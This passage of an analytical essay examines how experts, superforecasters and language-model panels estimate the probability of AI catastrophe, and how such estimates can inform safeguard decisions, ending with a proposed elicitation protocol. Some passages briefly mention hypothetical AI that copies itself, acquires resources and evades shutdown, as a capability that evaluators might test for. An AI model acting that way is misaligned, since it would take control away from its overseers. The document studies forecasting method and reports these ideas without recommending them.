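|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same question, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI that outperforms humans in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
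| Hours of work on the project | 80 | 31 |

The gap on existential catastrophe shrank by a fifth in percentage points. On the log-odds scale, however, the sceptics moved only about 3% of the way towards the concerned group's first answer, and the concerned group only about 5% of the way towards the sceptics'. If each group had considered the other as reliable as itself, both would have ended at 1.8%. By the formula given earlier for weighing a colleague's opinion, moving 3% of the way is right only if the other side's estimate is about a thirtieth as precise as your own.

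The debate may have caused little of even this small movement. Many participants did not attribute their changes to arguments they had heard. The organisers had also chosen people whose answers were far apart. Someone whose answer varies from week to week is more likely to be chosen when that answer is extreme, so their next answer will tend to be closer to the middle even without any discussion.

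The institute tested several explanations for the disagreement. Poor understanding did not seem to be the main one, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. One reader did notice that the sceptics' summary left out the concerned group's first point, that survival requires many things to go right. Different expectations for the next few years did not explain much either. The participants looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would bring the two sides closer. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that an AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. For the median pair of participants, the answer was expected to close only 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap.

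The groups differed more in how they thought about the future. The sceptics started from the view that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning. The concerned group started from the history of more intelligent species, such as humans, wiping out less intelligent ones. A new fact about AI can't easily overturn either starting point.

The gap between the two groups depended far more on the question than on the eight weeks of discussion. On existential catastrophe by 2100, the concerned group's final median was about 170 times the sceptics'. When the question covered the next thousand years and included large falls in population or wellbeing, the concerned group's median was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%. If a journalist had asked all 22 people for a p(doom) without giving a deadline or defining doom, the two groups might have seemed to agree.

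### The panel of 272 experts

The 21.5% estimate for dangerous AI capabilities, mentioned at the beginning, comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a Delphi study that ran in three rounds from September to November 2025. Of the 272 experts recruited from 37 countries, 214 completed all the rounds. The study covered 24 kinds of risk. For each one they said they knew about, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it could cause over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. On average, they gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm if business as usual continued. When they assumed practical and affordable precautions, five risks stayed above 10% and none fell below 5%.

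More than a million deaths, $100 billion in financial losses or a global collapse of democracy would each count as "catastrophic". One panellist wrote that AI-assisted scams already cost more than $20 billion a year, enough to reach the financial threshold in five years. Another objected that a million software engineers on $100,000 a year would reach it by being out of work for one year, which could happen even in a flourishing world. The panel's 10% for a given risk may therefore include a lot of fraud and unemployment. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with a much higher bar, such as 800 million deaths, produced estimates of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030.

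The form may have affected the numbers too. An expert who didn't know how to divide 100 points among five boxes might put 20 in each, which is close to the panel's highest average for catastrophic harm. If the form had split the top box in two, the same expert would have put a third of the points in those two boxes combined, rather than 20. The experts were clearly doing more than dividing the points evenly, because their averages differed between risks and fell for all 24 when they assumed precautions. But one panellist noticed that the precautions seemed to lower an estimate by about five points, and wondered how much of the change came from people subtracting a round number.

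In the second and third rounds, the form already contained each expert's earlier answers, to save them time. This offers some protection against group pressure, because leaving the number alone is easiest, but it also anchors the last answer to the first. An expert who skips a question because they are busy leaves the same answer on the form as one who considers everyone's arguments and decides not to change it.

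Panellists also saw histograms of the group's answers. A histogram gives them a less definite number to move towards than a median does, because it shows how many people disagree. But it still shows where most answers fall, and a panellist whose answer is far from the rest may wonder what they have missed.

Panellists received the histograms together with the experts' anonymous comments and an AI-generated summary of those comments. For the risk that AI pursues its own goals, the summary covered 12 comments and described the dominant view as scepticism about whether practical precautions would be enough. However, 125 of the panel's experts had said they had knowledge of that risk. A panellist who read only the summary might mistake the opinion of the few who commented for that of the whole panel.

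Saeri and colleagues do not compare the first and last rounds to see whether feedback changed the experts' ratings, but their data are public, so others could. The comments they published show that some experts did change their ratings. One raised the vulnerability of schools and universities from "minimally" to "highly" after agreeing with other panellists. Another changed several scores for the risks of an AI race after reading the comments. Others kept their ratings, including one who wrote, "It may not be consensus, but I stand by my rating." The researchers selected these excerpts to be clear and varied, so they do not show how common each reaction was.

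Despite feedback, the experts still disagreed sharply after three rounds about the probabilities of catastrophic harm, which are the estimates that attract the most attention. The feedback may have increased agreement on other points, such as that AI users and the public are highly vulnerable to most of the risks, but the experts could have agreed about that from the beginning.

Selection affects this study too. People could nominate themselves, and of the 826 experts the researchers invited directly or through colleagues, 163 took part. Each expert rated only the risks in their own field, and people often enter a field because they are worried about its risks. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge both problems. Many of the panellists are also named as authors of the paper, so they are publicly associated with its overall finding, although nobody can trace a rating back to an individual.

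### Forecasting what the panel will think

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, another project of the Forecasting Research Institute, repeatedly surveys experts, superforecasters and the public. One question described several scenarios for AI progress and asked what share of the panel would say in 2030 that each one had most closely matched events. For the "rapid" scenario, the average expert said 23%. The institute's report first presented such answers as the probability of each scenario, but the institute changed the wording after readers objected, according to the discussion under *Introducing LEAP*.

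The difference matters because two experts could both answer 23% while expecting very different things. One might be sure that progress will be slow but expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid anyway. The other might see a 23% chance of progress so fast that everyone calls it rapid. Asking people to predict their colleagues' opinions also makes them think about the group's views, and an anonymous survey is meant to keep those views from influencing the answer.

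In spring 2026, the panel forecast when AI would succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median forecasts of 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public. The superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts, although superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had been much less worried about extinction than the specialists. People can expect very capable AI soon and still think it unlikely to kill everyone. Both sides of the 2023 collaboration also expected very capable AI this century.

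### Panels of language models

Running a panel of experts takes months, so some researchers have tried using language models instead of experts, as Lorenz and Fritz did in their version of Delphi. In November 2026, Kauk put the AI Impacts question, word for word, to 241 language models from 33 developers. The median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. These results show a problem with replacing experts with models on AI risk, because the models' answers varied only a fifth as much as the researchers' answers to the same question.

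These models had not seen one another's answers, so their agreement did not come from discussion. Kauk thinks it probably comes from shared training data, which include published polls of experts, and from similar alignment methods. About 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, researchers, forecasters or similar sources. Nobody has measured how strongly the models' errors are correlated, but a panel of such models would probably look far more certain than is justified.

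The models' estimates were higher than the researchers' median of 5%. They may blend the survey's median and mean with the 10% and 20% figures that people such as Hinton have given in public. Letting the models reason for longer barely changed their estimates, as one would expect if they were recalling a number rather than working it out. But more expensive models gave higher estimates, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. Kauk suggests that more capable systems might be drawing on some knowledge of what they can do, but says the data do not show this.

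The convergence could also affect people's estimates, because someone who asks a chatbot about AI risk before filling in a survey will probably see a figure of around 10%, which can act as an anchor. If survey results begin to reflect those conversations and new models are trained on the results, the figure could become more common without anyone having learned more about the danger.

### Why did the two camps not converge?

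Students in Asch's experiments often repeated plainly wrong answers after a few minutes with strangers. After eight weeks together, the sceptics and the concerned participants had moved 3% and 5% of the way towards each other, respectively. Concluding from this that conformity hardly affects people who know the subject would require many assumptions.

Participants in the collaboration were split between two camps, whereas Asch's students each faced a unanimous majority alone. A sceptic in the collaboration had ten allies and eleven opponents, so conforming could mean keeping their original estimate. Since people conform more to a majority from their own group, loyalty would pull estimates together within each camp while keeping the camps apart. One tournament participant suspected that strong team identities had encouraged "tribal stubbornness" on both sides.

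The collaboration produced some indirect evidence of this. When the institute looked for future events that would change people's minds, one of the most informative for both groups was whether their own peers changed theirs. That could reflect loyalty or good sense, since people should take notice when peers whose judgement they respect revise an estimate. The studies did not measure loyalty separately, so its share of the explanation is unknown.

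Weak engagement probably explains part of the tournament's result, since feedback was slow, notes were hasty and many participants dropped out. But participants in the collaboration barely changed their estimates, even though they had video calls and could describe the opposing case. The sceptics worked a median of 80 hours and the concerned group 31. More hours might have helped, especially from the concerned group, but the sceptics very probably had enough time to understand the other side's argument.

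Anonymity is an even weaker explanation for the lack of convergence. It should reduce public compliance but not private acceptance, which is the likelier form of influence on such an uncertain question. Participants in the video calls could hear whom they were disagreeing with, and their estimates did not converge either.

Settled opinions are a better explanation. In the experiments by Sherif and by Deutsch and Gerard, the group had less influence on people who had first answered alone. The tournament's participants also recorded forecasts before they discussed anything, and many of the specialists had held their views for years. An expert who already knows that others say 20%, and has allowed for it, also has good reason not to move on hearing it again. However, the two sides' forecasts ended about 170-fold apart, so at least one side must have given the other's opinion very little weight.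 The participants may have had good grounds for that, or they may have been defending a position, as Karger and colleagues suspect.

How participants were selected probably matters at least as much. The collaboration's organisers sought people who disagreed strongly, which ruled out anyone whom earlier debates had already moved towards the middle. Most of those who were left had heard the opposing view before and kept their own. A study of such people tests conformity on those least likely to conform to the other side. They may have conformed to their own side long before the study, or joined that side because they already agreed with it.

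If people conformed strongly to their own social circle and very little to others, the tournament and the collaboration would have produced much the same results as they did. Established sceptics and campaigners are therefore poor subjects for studying how much a social circle shapes a person's p(doom). Newcomers, who were the most willing to raise their estimates at the Harvard event, would be better subjects if researchers could randomly assign them to spend time with one camp or the other.

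## When a stated probability can inform a decision

A probability is decision-relevant if the number, or a plausible change in it, would alter which action is best. In the 2023 collaboration, the sceptics ended at 0.12% and the worried experts at 20%, about a 170-fold difference. If the same action is best at both figures, someone deciding whether to pay for a safeguard can ignore the disagreement and any distortion from the social setting that stays within that range.

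### A threshold for action

Suppose a catastrophe has probability p and would cause a loss L, so the expected loss is pL. A safeguard costs C and removes a share r of the expected loss, which saves prL on average. It is worth taking when prL is greater than C, which means when

p > C/(rL)

The right-hand side is the decision threshold. If a disaster would cost $10 trillion and a safeguard would cut the expected loss by a tenth, the threshold is 0.1% for a safeguard that costs $1 billion and 5% for one that costs $50 billion.

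| Stated estimate | Expected saving | $1 billion safeguard (threshold 0.1%) | $50 billion safeguard (threshold 5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $10 billion | Worth it | Not worth it |
| 20% | $200 billion | Worth it | Worth it |

If an expert says 1%, the cheap safeguard is a mistake only if they are exaggerating more than tenfold. The decision about the expensive one would change if an expert who believes 4% said 6% because the host had just quoted some high figures. The five experts who spoke in turn averaged 2.6% or 11.3% depending on who went first. Both averages justify the cheap safeguard, but only the higher justifies the expensive one. A low threshold doesn't protect against every distortion. When the form changed, the public's median for extinction caused by AI fell from 2%, which would justify the cheap safeguard, to 1 in 30 million, which would not.

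In Fortune's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*, Hinton says the chance that AI takes control is very likely above 1% and below 99%, and that pretty much all the experts can agree on that. For anyone who accepts this range, it is enough to justify buying the cheap safeguard but doesn't help with the decision on the expensive one. Agreement may be weaker than Hinton suggests, since the tournament's superforecasters gave 0.38% for the narrower outcome of extinction. In October 2026, eight days after The Guardian published the interview in which Hinton defended 10–20%, *Geoffrey Hinton, the godfather of AI* (Alpañés, 2026) quoted him as putting the chance that AI "will destroy us" at 1%. The two figures may refer to different outcomes or periods, but if they don't, whether a reader favours the $50 billion safeguard would depend on which newspaper they read.

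Hinton's comparison of his number to a vehicle with a 10% chance of crashing is an argument about how much risk is acceptable. He was replying to Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who had called the 10–20% figure "not grounded on science". Constantin (2026), in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, quotes the version with a bus. Missing a bus means a delay of a few minutes, so even a 0.1% chance of a crash would keep most people off it. Slowing down AI would mean giving up far more, which the comparison leaves out.

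The formula requires a value for L, but no one agrees on how great a loss human extinction would be, and if L is large enough the threshold falls almost to zero. The decision then depends on r, that is, on whether the safeguard works. Gowers reports the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman's case for recruiting mathematicians to AI safety. Tsimerman argues that if they could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. The 0.1% must mean 0.1 percentage points, because a 0.1% cut in a 10% risk would save a tenth as many lives. This argument requires an estimate of the change in p, but not of p itself. It is hard to see how anyone would estimate a change that small, though. Some safeguards may also increase the risk, for example by giving the lead to a less careful developer, in which case r is negative and no value of p justifies the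 safeguard.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

Low thresholds raise a further problem for people who give very small estimates. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

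Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall probability is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. The chance of a flawed argument may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted.

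Suppose a sceptic has an argument that puts AI catastrophe at 0.01%. If the argument has a 5% chance of being wrong, and the risk is 4% if it is wrong, the overall probability is 0.21%. This is above the threshold for the cheap safeguard, while the sceptic's own figure was below it. The same correction lowers an estimate of 10% only to 9.7%. It also lowers very high estimates, but rarely enough to cross a threshold of 5%.

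This correction is meant for probabilities derived from an argument. A sceptic who gives 0.01% as an overall judgement has presumably already allowed for being wrong, so correcting it again would count the same doubt twice. It is worth asking the sceptic whether the number is an overall judgement or the result of an argument, because 0.01% leaves very little room for error.

### Why one figure seldom helps

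Most spoken estimates are unconditional, so they include the speaker's guess about what society will do. Suppose Clara and David agree that the chance of catastrophe is 20% without a law licensing the most powerful AI systems, and 4% with one. Clara is 90% sure the law will pass. Her overall estimate is

0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 20% = 5.6%

David thinks the law has only a 10% chance of passing, so his estimate is 18.4%. He and Clara disagree only about whether the law will pass, but a newspaper would present her as an optimist about AI and him as a pessimist. An official might quote Clara's 5.6% as a reason not to pursue the law, although she thinks the risk is 20% without it.

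Identical figures can also mislead, because experts who disagree about the law's effect can state the same probability. One who thinks the law is useless might say 10% whether or not it passes. Another who shares Clara's view of AI but gives the law a 62.5% chance of passing would also say 10%.

The unconditional figure suits people who can't affect the outcome. Someone deciding how much to save for old age should include the chance that the law passes, just as they would include the chance of a recession. But a government deciding whether to pass the law can't sensibly treat its own choice as something to forecast.

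### Estimates with and without a policy

The government needs two estimates from each expert, one with a named policy in place and one without it. If an expert says 10% without the policy and 6% with it, the policy removes 4 percentage points of risk. If the catastrophe would cause a $10 trillion loss, the policy is worth up to $400 billion.

A pair of estimates can also be more robust than a single one, because some of the distortion affects both and partly cancels when they are compared. How much cancels depends on the form of the distortion.

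| What the setting does | Without the policy | With the policy | Difference | Share of risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 6% | 4 points | 40% |
| Adds 3 points to both answers | 13% | 9% | 4 points | 31% |
| Doubles the odds in both answers | 18.2% | 11.3% | 6.9 points | 38% |
| Halves only the answer with the policy | 10% | 3% | 7 points | 70% |

If an audience makes experts add a few points to every probability, the difference between their estimates with and without a policy doesn't change. If it makes them double their odds instead, that difference is badly off, but the share of risk the policy removes is nearly right. Small probabilities are probably distorted more in the second way, since a person who believes 0.1% is unlikely to add as many points as one who believes 20%. An official who trusts an expert's estimate that a policy would remove 40% of the risk can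 therefore use it without trusting the expert's 10% for the risk itself. If the policy costs $50 billion and a catastrophe would cause $10,000 billion in losses, the policy breaks even at a risk of 50/(0.4 × 10,000), or 1.25%, and the official only has to judge whether the risk is higher than that.

Distortions in the two answers don't cancel when the speaker or the audience cares about the policy itself. A campaigner for the licensing law has a motive to raise the first answer and lower the second, and a company that opposes the law has the opposite motive. Either speaker's pair of answers could be further from their beliefs than a single p(doom) would be.

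The condition can also carry information unrelated to the policy's effect. Suppose governments will agree a treaty if, and only if, there is a frightening accident, and an accident would mean that AI is more dangerous than people thought. An expert might put the probability of catastrophe at 5% if there is no accident and no treaty. After an accident, the expert might put it at 40% without a treaty and 20% with one. Asked only for the probability "if there is a treaty" and "if there isn't", the expert would correctly answer 20% and 5%. Those answers make the treaty appear to quadruple the risk, when it actually halves the risk that follows an accident. The question therefore has to describe the same circumstances with and without the policy.

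Saeri and colleagues came closer to this than most studies, because they asked their panel of 272 experts for estimates under both business as usual and practical precautions. News coverage could omit one of the two sets. For example, the chart in Scribner shows only the business-as-usual estimates, such as 21% for cyberattacks and weapons and 12.8% for false information. Even with both sets, a government could not have used the difference directly, because "practical precautions" is not a policy that anyone can cost or vote on.

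### The case against saying a number

Some critics think people should stop stating these probabilities in public, partly because the numbers suggest false precision. Someone who says "10%" sounds able to distinguish it from 8% or 12%, yet Hinton himself told CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that putting numbers on speculation gives it undeserved credibility. They accept that waiting for concrete evidence may mean waiting too long, but argue that governments also have to set priorities and give little attention to risks such as an alien invasion.

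Another complaint, made by Shendruk, is that a famous expert's p(doom) rests only on reputation, so listeners have to trust the expert because there is no method to check. In Shendruk's view, averaging many experts' estimates doesn't help because it combines many baseless numbers into one. Gold accepts that probabilities can be useful for comparing and updating beliefs, but wants people in AI companies to warn the public by explaining how things could go wrong, without giving a figure. Huang went further and called predictions of extinction irresponsible, in CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"* (2026). Huang has an obvious interest in calming fears about AI because Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies depend on, but he could still be right.

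The economics writer Tim Harford worries more about what the numbers replace. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) compares many predictions to snack food, good for small talk, attention and reputation but not nourishing. Even an accurate forecast may not help anyone decide what to do. Harford retells a story about a large mainframe maker whose planners carefully forecast world demand for computing power but never seriously asked whether that power would be in mainframes or in laptops and games consoles. A perfect forecast would not have saved them. Likewise, a government with an accurate p(doom) would still not know what to guard against.

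Harford sees some promise in a project called the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI forecasters predict AI disasters of different sizes, starting with the loss of a thousand lives or a billion pounds. People will be able to check the forecasts of small disasters against what happens. The forecasters put the chance that AI kills roughly a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. If the loss were still only $10 trillion, which is surely too low for a billion deaths, the 2030 forecast would be low enough to reject the $50 billion safeguard against such a disaster before then, but it wouldn't settle whether to buy the cheap one.

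### What words leave out

Dropping numbers is a problem because words hide larger disagreements than numbers do. In 1951, American intelligence analysts called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia within the year a "serious possibility". According to the chapter *Words of estimative probability*, Sherman Kent, who helped run the office responsible, took this to mean about 65%. When he asked the board members, who had all approved the sentence, what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

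Words are even less useful for stating low probabilities. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014) complain in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* that "remote" in official intelligence language can mean one in ten, one in a hundred or one in a million. These probabilities fall on different sides of both thresholds in the example above. Replacing "10%" with "serious risk" therefore removes the false precision, but also the only information that can be compared with a cost.

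A government that turns down the $50 billion safeguard is acting as if the risk were below 5%, even if it refuses to estimate that risk. "Probability assessments cannot be avoided," the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman said in a talk described in Hamilton College's *confronting the fog of war*. The book chapter *Subjective Probability and International Politics* adds that one can regard all such judgements as meaningless, but that no foreign policy analyst could accept the implications. Nearly every important judgement in that field is subjective, so an analyst who rejected them all would have little left to say.

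This reply is weaker than it seems, because a decision shows only whether someone's probability is above or below a threshold. If the threshold is 5%, someone at 5.1% and someone at 90% will make the same purchase. A government can also look first for policies that would be worth having even if the risk from AI were negligible, such as better defences against cyberattacks, and it doesn't need a p(doom) to justify them. But such policies may not be enough, and the unreliability of the estimates doesn't justify either doing nothing or doing a lot.

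One podcast host who asks every guest the question defends it as a way of sorting people. The host argues that the answer carries only about one bit of information, but an important one, because a guest at 0.1% and a guest at 90% will misunderstand each other about policy until both have stated their estimates. That seems right, and a decision that depends on a threshold often requires knowing only which side of it the estimate falls on. The defence is modest, though. Most of the figures in the September exchange came without a policy or a cost, so Harford's complaint applies to them even if dropping the number, as Gold proposes, would leave listeners knowing less.

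### The bin Laden briefing

In the spring of 2011, President Barack Obama had to decide whether to send troops to a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, where Osama bin Laden might be living. Friedman and the economist Richard Zeckhauser reconstruct how Obama's advisers presented the odds. At a meeting in March, the leader of the CIA team hunting bin Laden put the chance as high as 95%. Michael Morell, the agency's deputy director of intelligence, said 60%. Most people said about 80%, and some went as low as 40% or even 30%.

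Obama reportedly complained that this gave him "not more certainty but more confusion", and concluded that the odds were about even. He later said that "this was still a 55-45 situation" (quoted by KUER, 2014).

Friedman and Zeckhauser think the spread should not have been so confusing. If one adviser says 40%, another says 80%, and you find them equally credible, it is like drawing a marble from one of two urns without knowing which. One urn has 40 red marbles in every hundred and the other has 80, so your chance of drawing red is 60%. The same reasoning turns figures of 40%, 60%, 80% and 95% into 69%, or odds of more than 2 to 1.

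The advisers' estimates did not all deserve equal weight. The lowest, 40%, came from a "Red Team" whose job was to attack the evidence, so it was low by design. Leaving it out raises the average to 78%. The team leader may have said 95% to push the president into acting, expecting others to go lower. Morell had lived through the mistaken assessments of Iraq's weapons and had become wary of partial evidence. He thought the estimates differed because of people's past experience, since everyone had the same intelligence. Someone who knew the advisers and their methods could have weighed all this before the meeting, but the president had to do it while listening.

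Calling it even odds discarded most of the information in the advisers' estimates. People often say "fifty-fifty" when they mean that they don't know, and here it gave the sceptical estimates more influence than they deserved. Caution may also have played a part. Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that caution should affect how outcomes are weighed, not the probability itself. If an AI adviser believes 3% but says 6% to be on the safe side, the stated figure crosses the 5% threshold, and a minister who already gives the loss heavy weight will count caution twice.

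The mistake probably didn't change whether the raid went ahead. Obama approved it while believing the odds were about even, so his threshold can't have been much above 50%, and he would have given the same order at 69%. A president who required odds of at least 60% would have called off the raid because of the mistake. Bin Laden was there, but one outcome can't show whether 60% or 95% was the better judgement.

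The urn argument is harder to apply to AI. For the bin Laden figures, it makes little difference whether you average the probabilities (69%) or the log-odds (75%). The two camps in the 2023 collaboration ended at 0.12% and 20%, which gives a plain average of 10% but a log-odds average of 1.7%, and the $50 billion safeguard is worth buying only if you use the plain average. That average makes sense if you think one camp is right and can't tell which, while averaging log-odds makes more sense if both camps are making errors in reading the same evidence. It isn't obvious which is true of the AI dispute, so an adviser who reports a single combined figure should say how they got it.

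Neither average works if the advisers hold different evidence. Friedman and Zeckhauser imagine two analysts who both put the chance that a country will attack its neighbour at 5%. One learns of secret arms imports and moves to 30%, and the other learns of unannounced air force exercises and moves to 40%. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, someone who knew both should estimate about 84%, well above either analyst's figure. Friedman and Zeckhauser therefore want everyone to see the same material before making an estimate.

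They also think the president needed to know how far the estimate might move by a given date as new intelligence arrived, which they call its responsiveness. Suppose the estimate is 70% and the threshold for a raid is 50%. In one of their scenarios, analysts have run out of ways to learn more, and their estimate a month later is equally likely to be 60%, 70% or 80%. All three are above the threshold, so waiting gains nothing and gives bin Laden another month to notice that someone is watching. In another scenario, there is a 35% chance of confirming within the month that he is there, a 15% chance of confirming that he isn't, and a 50% chance of learning nothing. The estimate today is still 70%, but waiting has a 15% chance of preventing a raid on the wrong house.

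The same addition would make an AI expert's 10% more useful. If the expert expects next year's research to change the estimate to 9% or 11%, a government has no reason to delay the $50 billion safeguard. If the estimate is equally likely to become 2% or 18%, a year's delay has an even chance of saving the money, and the government has to weigh that against the chance that the catastrophe happens before the safeguard is in place.

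## A protocol for eliciting AI catastrophe probabilities

A government considering a policy needs each expert's probability of catastrophe with and without that policy. The eight steps below are one way to get those numbers from a panel of perhaps 20 to 40 people. They broadly follow the IDEA protocol, since panels of that kind have done fairly well on questions with known answers. We have made additions to the protocol because nobody will be able to score the experts' answers about AI catastrophe.

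1. Write a question that fixes the outcome, the date and the policy. For example: "What is the probability that AI kills more than 90% of humanity before 2036, if no country licenses advanced AI systems?" A second version supposes that a specific licensing law takes effect tomorrow and that everything else stays as it is.
2. Before the experts meet or receive any figures, collect a sealed estimate from each of them, with a few lines of reasons. Someone outside the panel holds the list that links names to code numbers. Experts who think that no meaningful number exists can tick a box to say so.
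3. Ask for the independent impression first and the all-things-considered estimate second. Then ask which published figures the expert remembers, and what they expect the panel's median to be.
4. Give a random half of the experts a form in percentages and the other half a form in odds ("1 in X"). Neither form lists example risks.
5. Circulate the reasons without names or numbers, and let the experts question one another about them.
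6. Show everyone all the first estimates at the same moment, as unnamed points on a line with no median marked.
7. Take a second private estimate in the same format, and ask what changed the expert's mind, if anything did.
8. Publish both sets of estimates, how far each coded expert moved, and the reasons, including those of experts who stayed put.

| Step | Distortion it targets | Support |
|---|---|---|
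| 1. Fixed question | Experts answer different questions | Tested on AI risk; the policy wording is untested there |
| 2. Sealed estimates | Anchoring on colleagues, influence of the first speaker | Tested elsewhere |
| 3. Two kinds of estimate | Counting the same evidence twice | Untested |
| 4. Random format | Anchoring on the form | Tested on AI risk, but only with the public |
| 5. Reasons before numbers | The pull of the median | Tested elsewhere, in part |
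| 6. Simultaneous reveal | Order effects and cascades | Tested elsewhere |
| 7. Second private estimate | Public compliance | Tested elsewhere |
| 8. Full publication | A false appearance of consensus | Untested |

The grades for steps 1 and 4 are generous. Studies on AI risk show that wording and format change people's answers, but they don't show that these steps improve the answers.

The policy wording in step 1 comes from *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021), in which forecasters predicted the effects of Covid policies. Governments tend to mandate masks when many people are already dying, so the researchers told forecasters to assume that each policy started immediately, with all else equal.

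Step 3 is the most speculative. Hinton separated his own view from his colleagues', but perhaps most experts can't set aside figures they have heard for years. The question about remembered figures gives a rough check. If experts who remember a figure of 10% also report independent impressions near 10%, the remembered figure may have influenced those impressions.

Randomising the format in step 4 measures the distortion but doesn't remove it. If the percentage form gives a median of 3% and the odds form gives 1 in 10,000, the panel should publish both and say that it doesn't know which is closer to what its members believe. The panel could instead use a list of yes-or-no questions ("Is it above 1%? Above 2%?"), but Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, cites an experiment by Pavel Atanasov and colleagues in which such lists took twice as long as other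 forms and more people dropped out.

Another way to handle small probabilities is to split the outcome into steps. Murray and colleagues do this for cyberattacks by estimating the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance that each stage succeeds and the damage. A 1% risk might become three successive steps of 20%, 25% and 20%, which are easier to think about. The product is too low if the experts overlook another route to the same disaster, and they could easily overlook several routes to human extinction. Murray and colleagues have tested their method most extensively on cyberattacks, where the routes are much better known.

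A panel with a little more time should collect an extra estimate between steps 5 and 6. Experts who change their estimates at that point have seen arguments but no numbers, so the panel's median cannot have influenced them. This separates the effect of arguments from the effect of numbers imperfectly, because readers can roughly infer a writer's estimate from a page of reasons for expecting near-certain catastrophe.

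Step 8 matters because a panel's final figures may not show how it reached them. Ezra Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that in the private first stage of the 2022 tournament, the median probability of extinction caused by AI was 6% among AI experts and 0.5% among superforecasters. By the end, the gap between the two medians had roughly halved in percentage points, but their ratio had fallen only from 12 to 8. Karger warned that news during the tournament may have caused some of the change.

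Publishing each group's forecasts separately can also matter, because a single merged median would hide the differences between groups. Clancy (2024) used the tournament's forecasts in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* to ask whether speeding up science is worth the added danger of engineered pandemics. The domain experts' forecasts implied an annual extinction risk 140 times the superforecasters', and the answer could depend on which group's forecasts he used.

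### Paying for care when nobody can score the answer

Forecasting tournaments reward accuracy with a proper scoring rule, a formula under which people expect their best score when they report what they believe. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend a logarithmic rule for small probabilities. Suppose one forecaster gives an event 1%, another gives it 0.1%, and it happens. The usual Brier rule, based on squared errors, gives them almost the same penalty (1.96 and 2.00 out of a maximum of 2). Under the logarithmic rule, they score −4.6 and −6.9, so the second forecaster does clearly worse for giving a probability ten times lower.

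No such rule works for human extinction, because nobody would be left to pay or collect. Lehmann points out that the rule would also distort answers, since someone who can collect only if the disaster doesn't happen does best by reporting a probability of zero. A flat fee removes that incentive but doesn't reward extra effort.

One remedy is to pay for short-range forecasts that have some link to the catastrophe. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock suggest arranging them in a conditional tree, where experts estimate the final outcome separately for each answer to an earlier question. If the early question is a good one, the average estimate differs a lot between branches and experts disagree little within each branch. Suppose a panel puts catastrophe at 12% if AI passes some test by 2028 and at 4% if it doesn't, and the experts' estimates in each branch have a standard deviation of 4 points. Dividing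 the 8-point difference by 4 gives a score of 2. The score would be near zero for a useless question, such as their example of whether the Red Sox win the World Series.

The weakness is that even the best questions in the 2023 collaboration were only slightly linked to the catastrophe estimate. According to Karger, the sceptics there would have gone from 0.1% to 1% if an independent body had found that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown. But they gave that finding a 1% chance, so by their own figures its absence would lower their estimate only from 0.1% to 0.09%. Karger also notes that a flat line and the beginning of an exponential curve look alike, so people who expect very different futures may make the same forecasts for the next few years.

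*Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) proves that a forecaster who wants a low average Brier score should avoid uncertain questions. With an average of 0.09, they should skip every question whose true probability lies between 10% and 90%, even if they know that probability exactly. A panel can prevent this by requiring every member to answer every question. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) describes another problem, which is that people examine forecasts only after an extreme event, as they did after the 2008 financial crisis. Scoring a panel only after an AI accident would favour whoever always predicts accidents, so the organisers should set the scoring dates beforehand.

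#### Predicting another panel

Reciprocal scoring 
scores forecasts against other people's forecasts when the true answer isn't available. The organisers split the forecasters into two teams, and each forecaster earns more the closer their forecast is to the other team's median. If you expect the other team to work hard and report honestly, your best guess at its median may also be your best guess at the truth.

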